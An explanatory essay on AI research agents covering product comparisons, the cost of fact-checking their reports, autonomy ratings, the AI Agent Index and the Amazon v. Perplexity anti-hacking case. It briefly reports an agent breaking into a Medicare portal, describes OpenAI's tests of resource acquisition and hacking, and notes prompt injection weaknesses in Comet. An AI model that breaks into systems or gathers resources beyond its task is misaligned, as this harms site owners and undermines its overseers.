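In October 2026, Mikah Sargent of the podcast *Hands-On AI* asked four products about replacing the heating in a Sacramento home with a heat pump, including the available rebates and tax credits. TWiT's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026) reports that ordinary search in ChatGPT took two and a half minutes and got all the key facts right, while ChatGPT's deep research took four minutes and made a major mistake about the tax credit. Perplexity's report was accurate and needed little editing, and Claude's was generally correct but too long. Gemini's report took the longest, at seven minutes, and needed heavy correction despite its 40 sources.

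This comparison used one question, apparently with one run per product, and the published account is AI-generated text that a person reviewed. Runs can vary a lot, so a second attempt might have changed the order. Still, the comparison shows that a longer run can leave the user with more work.

Checking a whole report is hard even for specialists. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, had PhD-level researchers check claims in reports on questions from their own fields. The claims included 143 hidden tests, 120 of which contained a planted error. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the tests correctly. Since only 23 of the tests were sound, they must have accepted at least 33 of the planted errors.

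Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over three further rounds, in which they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of automated checkers. Seeing the same claims again could also have helped. But in one comparison they corrected themselves on 22% of the test claims when the checker was right, and on none when it was wrong, so the checker's evidence probably accounts for most of the improvement.

The project took more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims from 20 reports, or about 25 minutes per claim across all rounds. At that rate, checking all 142 statements in an average GPT-5 report from *DeepTRACE* would take about 60 hours. Huang and colleagues' automated checker costs about $1.16 per claim, or $165 for the same report, and agreed with the experts' final verdicts on 83% of claims. The checker is itself a research agent and can run up to ten searches per claim, or about 1,400 for the report.

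Few readers need to check everything. The Sacramento homeowner could have caught the most expensive mistake in ChatGPT's report by spending a few minutes looking up the tax credit on the government's website. Finding out whether the report missed a better rebate is harder, because she would have to redo the search she had asked the agent to do.

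## How developers, researchers and courts classify research agents

Companies that sell research systems, researchers who track them and judges who hear complaints about them all need to know whether a system counts as an agent, and each group has settled on an answer that suits its own decisions. A homeowner checking a system's report on heat pumps doesn't need to know whether an agent wrote it.

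### OpenAI's autonomy rating

In its safety document of February 2025, OpenAI called deep research a "new agentic capability" and rated it medium for "model autonomy", on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. The rating was part of the decision about whether to launch the product, because the company's rules at the time allowed it to release only models that scored medium or below with safety measures in place.

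OpenAI based very little of the rating on web research. It had the model repair real software, enter 75 data-science competitions, reproduce code changes made by the company's engineers and answer questions from its job interviews. Other tasks were steps a model might take to acquire resources by itself, such as setting up a server to run a second language model.

OpenAI raised the rating to medium because of the model's results on the software repairs. The model completed 68% of the repairs and earned at least a bronze medal in the competitions 11% of the time. Both results were the same with or without web browsing. OpenAI did not raise the rating to high because the model still did poorly on tests of real machine-learning research.

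"Autonomy" here means the ability to complete long technical tasks that could help an AI system improve itself or gather resources. OpenAI told the model to set up a server, so the tests can't show whether a model asked about California's energy use would set one up without being told to, in order to get a better answer. The theory of instrumental subgoals is about that second case.

The document's cybersecurity rating looks more relevant after the break-ins of 2026. Deep research was the first model OpenAI rated medium in that category. It solved 70% of professional-level hacking exercises with browsing and 47% without, given up to twelve attempts at each. OpenAI attributed most of the benefit of browsing to solutions the model found online. This rating also measures whether the model can hack when told to, not whether it would do so to answer a question.

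Anthropic's 2024 guide for developers, *Building effective agents*, distinguishes agents from workflows. A workflow follows a path that people coded in advance, while in an agent the model directs its own process and chooses its tools. By this standard, a deep research product is an agent. The guide helps engineers decide which kind of system to build, so its definition depends on whether the model directs the steps, not on how those steps affect other people. A model that only reads pages can therefore be as much an agent as one that buys things.

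### Whether deep research is in the AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. None of its 95 candidates was a separate deep research product. The Index lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as whole products, so it covers their research features only as part of those products.

To be included, a product had to meet four criteria for agency, based partly on the features that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2023. It had to work with little supervision, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, affect its environment directly, and handle new and loosely specified tasks. It also had to be publicly available and important, for example because its developer was worth at least a billion dollars.

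A deep research product would easily meet most of these criteria. The difficult one is affecting the environment, for which Staufer and colleagues require the ability to choose tools and "write access to a computer". A research agent that runs Python in a sandbox can write files there, so it arguably meets the literal requirement. But the criterion is meant to identify systems that substantially change their surroundings, and a run that reads pages and writes a report usually does not. Staufer and colleagues similarly separate browser agents from chat products with web search, which they describe as mainly retrieving and summarising.

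The Index's researchers found their candidates partly by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in their research modes, for the most significant AI agents. One prompt specified that these should be "actually agentic, not just AI chatbots". The research modes have no entries of their own because the Index lists products, and a research mode is one setting within a product. Their absence is therefore weak evidence that deep research isn't agentic.

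"Research" was one of six categories in the 2024 edition of the AI Agent Index, according to its *Further Details* page. The 2025 edition instead sorts agents by whether people use them through a chat, through a browser or as part of a company's workflow. Twelve of its 30 agents are advertised for research or synthesizing information.

### Five levels of autonomy

The Index also gives each product a level of autonomy, using a scale from Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without the user's involvement, and they name each level after the user's role. To illustrate the levels, they imagine the same agent at each one, researching the economic effects of generative AI in the United States, and describe what happens when it can't access something it needs.

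| Level | The user's role | What happens at a closed page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The user does the browsing and decides what to do |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent reports the paywall, and the user decides whether to get the article |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent asks for sign-in details that only the user has |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks for login details where it can use them, and otherwise skips the article |
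| 5 | Observer | The agent keeps trying solutions or changes its approach, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues put the version of Gemini Deep Research available in June 2025 at level 3. The user can comment on its plan, but the agent does most of the planning and all of the work. Staufer and colleagues place deep research from level 3 to level 5, and ordinary chat in the same products at level 1.

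The level varies because it depends on the controls around the model. The 2025 version of ChatGPT's deep research left the user close to an observer's role. The controls that OpenAI added in February 2026 moved it towards level 3, and Feng and colleagues associate direct editing of the plan with level 2. None of these changes required a model that makes fewer decisions for itself. The level also describes what the user may do, so someone who approves the plan without reading it is still classed as a consultant, even though they are acting as an observer.

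OpenAI's rating and these levels both use the word "autonomy", but one can't be converted into the other. A very capable model could operate at level 1 if it had to ask before every step. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they understand as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Their example of high autonomy and low agency is an agent that runs all day without supervision but has only a calculator as a tool. A research agent limited to cached pages would be a milder case.

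*Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of autonomy measure, based on the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role. On one scale based on the agent's role, level 2 is "AI as a consultant", meaning that the AI gives substantial help when a person calls on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the AI is in charge of the work. A company that describes its agent as "consultant-level" could therefore mean nearly opposite things, depending on the scale it uses.

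*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the Feng levels for companies that build their own agents, and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. This is reasonable when agents are otherwise equal, but the level is a poor guide to risk without a list of the agent's tools. A level-5 agent that reads only stored pages may need less control than a level-3 agent with access to the user's email.

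### Amazon's complaint about Comet

Courts have had to decide who is responsible when such a system visits a website whose owner has told it to stay away. The leading case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, concerns shopping, but much of it depends on how page requests reach a website, which also matters for research agents.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional AI feature called the Assistant. A user might ask it to find a product on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, where AI systems work out what to do next. The servers send back instructions, which the Assistant carries out in the browser on the user's computer. Only that browser exchanges data with Amazon.

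According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and under a similar Californian law. The federal act forbids intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation. It carries criminal penalties and lets victims sue.

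Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* describes Amazon's allegation that Perplexity disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that weakened Amazon's advertising and upselling. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in northern California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws. The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data they had obtained there.

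Chesney relied on a 2016 decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's social media accounts in one place, and it kept using Facebook with its users' consent after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this was unauthorised access. Customers' permission hadn't protected Power Ventures, so it was reasonable to think it wouldn't protect Perplexity either.

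Perplexity appealed, and by 17 March two Ninth Circuit judges had suspended the order (SiliconANGLE, *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon*, 2026). Perplexity argued in its opening brief that the agent did nothing different from a person visiting the store in a web browser (Law360, *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order*, 2026). Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of federal and state law (Konnath, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, 2026).

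The main dispute was over who controlled the Assistant's steps. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) explains that Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser feature that fills in a saved address. Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant instructions for moving around the store, so its actions were Perplexity's. Amazon's account describes the technology better, because a browser feature that fills in an address doesn't decide which page to open next.

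### The case for Perplexity

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, supported Perplexity together with Mozilla, the AI research group EleutherAI and others. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) argues that Comet is several systems, on different computers and under different people's control, though it may look like a single agent on Perplexity's servers. According to the brief, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's and the user's password stays on the user's device, so only the user enters Amazon's computers.

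The brief also argues that most of Amazon's pages are public. In an earlier case involving hiQ Labs, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that a page open to everyone has no access restrictions, so nobody can open it "without authorization" under the act. This argument is weaker for purchases and order histories, which require an account.

EFF also worried more broadly that websites could use a criminal law to ban any software they dislike, including password managers and screen readers for blind people. It cited research on Amazon itself, in which ProPublica journalists wrote a program that posed as an ordinary shopper and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many customers. EFF warned in the brief that people who write such programs could be prosecuted under Amazon's reading of the law.

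One of the appeal judges raised a similar concern at the hearing on 11 June, speaking of possible "unintended consequences" of upholding the order under a law that predates such products by decades (Riley, 2026, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*).

### "A tool, not a person"

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The court was the first federal appeals court to apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law, to agentic AI, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

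The court started with the wording of the act, which applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. The court read that word to mean a person, so the Assistant itself can't break this law. It called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", no matter how advanced it is at present (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

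That left either the user or Perplexity as the one who had accessed Amazon. The Supreme Court defines accessing a computer as entering the system itself or a part of it. Because the user's browser had entered Amazon's system and Perplexity's servers had not, the court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

The court supported this by observing that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". According to the opinion, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant "relies on direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers". The reliance on Perplexity's instructions could just as well support Amazon, since whoever supplies the instructions has a good deal of control. The route the data took seems to have settled the matter.

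The judges distinguished Comet from Power Ventures on the same point, because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook. The earlier court had also focused on whether Power Ventures had permission, and had assumed that it was the one accessing Facebook. The judges compared Comet with a browser extension that, in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, collected data Meta had already sent to a user's computer. The Assistant was more active than the extension, but the company's servers did not contact the website in either case.

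The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused. They feared that Amazon's reading could criminalise people for merely using an AI browser. To show harm, Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the court found this evidence weak and abstract, and Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing.

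### What the court left open

The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under these two laws on the evidence so far. They wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had lost the $5,000 that the federal act requires. On 10 September, ZwillGen reported that the case was continuing in the district court.

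Amazon can still enforce its terms of service, and such claims can succeed. Ropes & Gray point out that hiQ, after winning under the anti-hacking law, lost to LinkedIn for breaching the site's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

The court also accepted that a company might "access" a website if it had more control over its agent, or if its servers contacted the site directly. Most deep research runs fit the second description. When ChatGPT or Gemini opens a page, the request normally comes from the developer's servers, and the user's computer may be switched off. The Assistant's status as a tool would then give the developer little protection, because the developer would be the one using it. The website's owner would still have to show that the access was unauthorised, which is hard for public pages after the hiQ case and easier for pages behind a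 login.

Users also give research agents less specific direction. Comet's user sent the Assistant to Amazon, but a person who asks for a report on car-sharing clubs may not know which sites the system will visit. It would be odd to hold her responsible if the system breaks the terms of a website she has never heard of.

Commenting on McCarthy's guest post on his blog, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that Amazon might be able to sue Perplexity's customers if Perplexity isn't the one accessing Amazon. He also expects expensive disputes over how much help a company can give before it becomes the legal actor, since the court drew no clear line. He is torn on the policy because websites will claim too much power over visitors if the law lets them, but Amazon had said plainly that it did not want these visits. McCarthy is happier with the result and thinks a better precedent has replaced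 a bad one. EFF also welcomed the decision, in which the judges credited EFF's brief with the clearest description of Comet.

### One product with two labels

The AI Agent Index rates Comet at level 4 to 5, the highest autonomy it found, and notes that the user has hardly any chance to take over or give feedback while Comet works. The Ninth Circuit called Comet's Assistant a tool that relies on the user's direction. These statements are compatible because the user gives direction at the start and Perplexity's systems then choose the clicks, as EFF's own brief explains. Even a level-5 agent has a user, since Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request.

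The court uses "tool" for something that can't be the "whoever" in a criminal statute. A corporation can be, although it has no mind of its own, so the category depends more on who can be held responsible for an act than on how decisions are made. Engineers use "agent" for a system whose model directs the steps. A system can therefore be a tool in the court's sense and an agent in the engineering sense, just as the law holds an owner liable for damage to a neighbour's garden even though the dog chose its own route across it.

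The two senses affect each other in one respect. The court left open a different result if the agent were more autonomous or the developer had more control, so lawyers in later cases will need engineers to explain who made which decisions. A developer could then have reason to describe its product as highly independent in an advertisement and as a mere browser feature in court, which is a reason to give both descriptions less weight.

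### Why neither label is a safety rating

The ruling settled, for now, whether Amazon could use an anti-hacking law against Perplexity, but it did not establish that Comet is safe to use. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluations of Comet as an agent and no outside testing. They also report that security researchers found several prompt injection weaknesses in it in 2025, which its legal status as a tool does not fix.

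Calling a system an agent doesn't show that it is dangerous. Feng and colleagues think even level 5 may be justified in a closed environment. Developers could help by publishing more safety information. Of the Index's 240 safety entries, 135 are blank because the researchers found no public information, though developers may have run tests privately. Only four of the 30 agents come with safety evaluations of the agent itself.

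Deciding who is responsible for a system also does little to predict what it will do when it can't access a page. In the Medicare break-in, OpenAI had both built the agent and given it the task, so no separate user shared the blame, yet the agent still broke into the portal.
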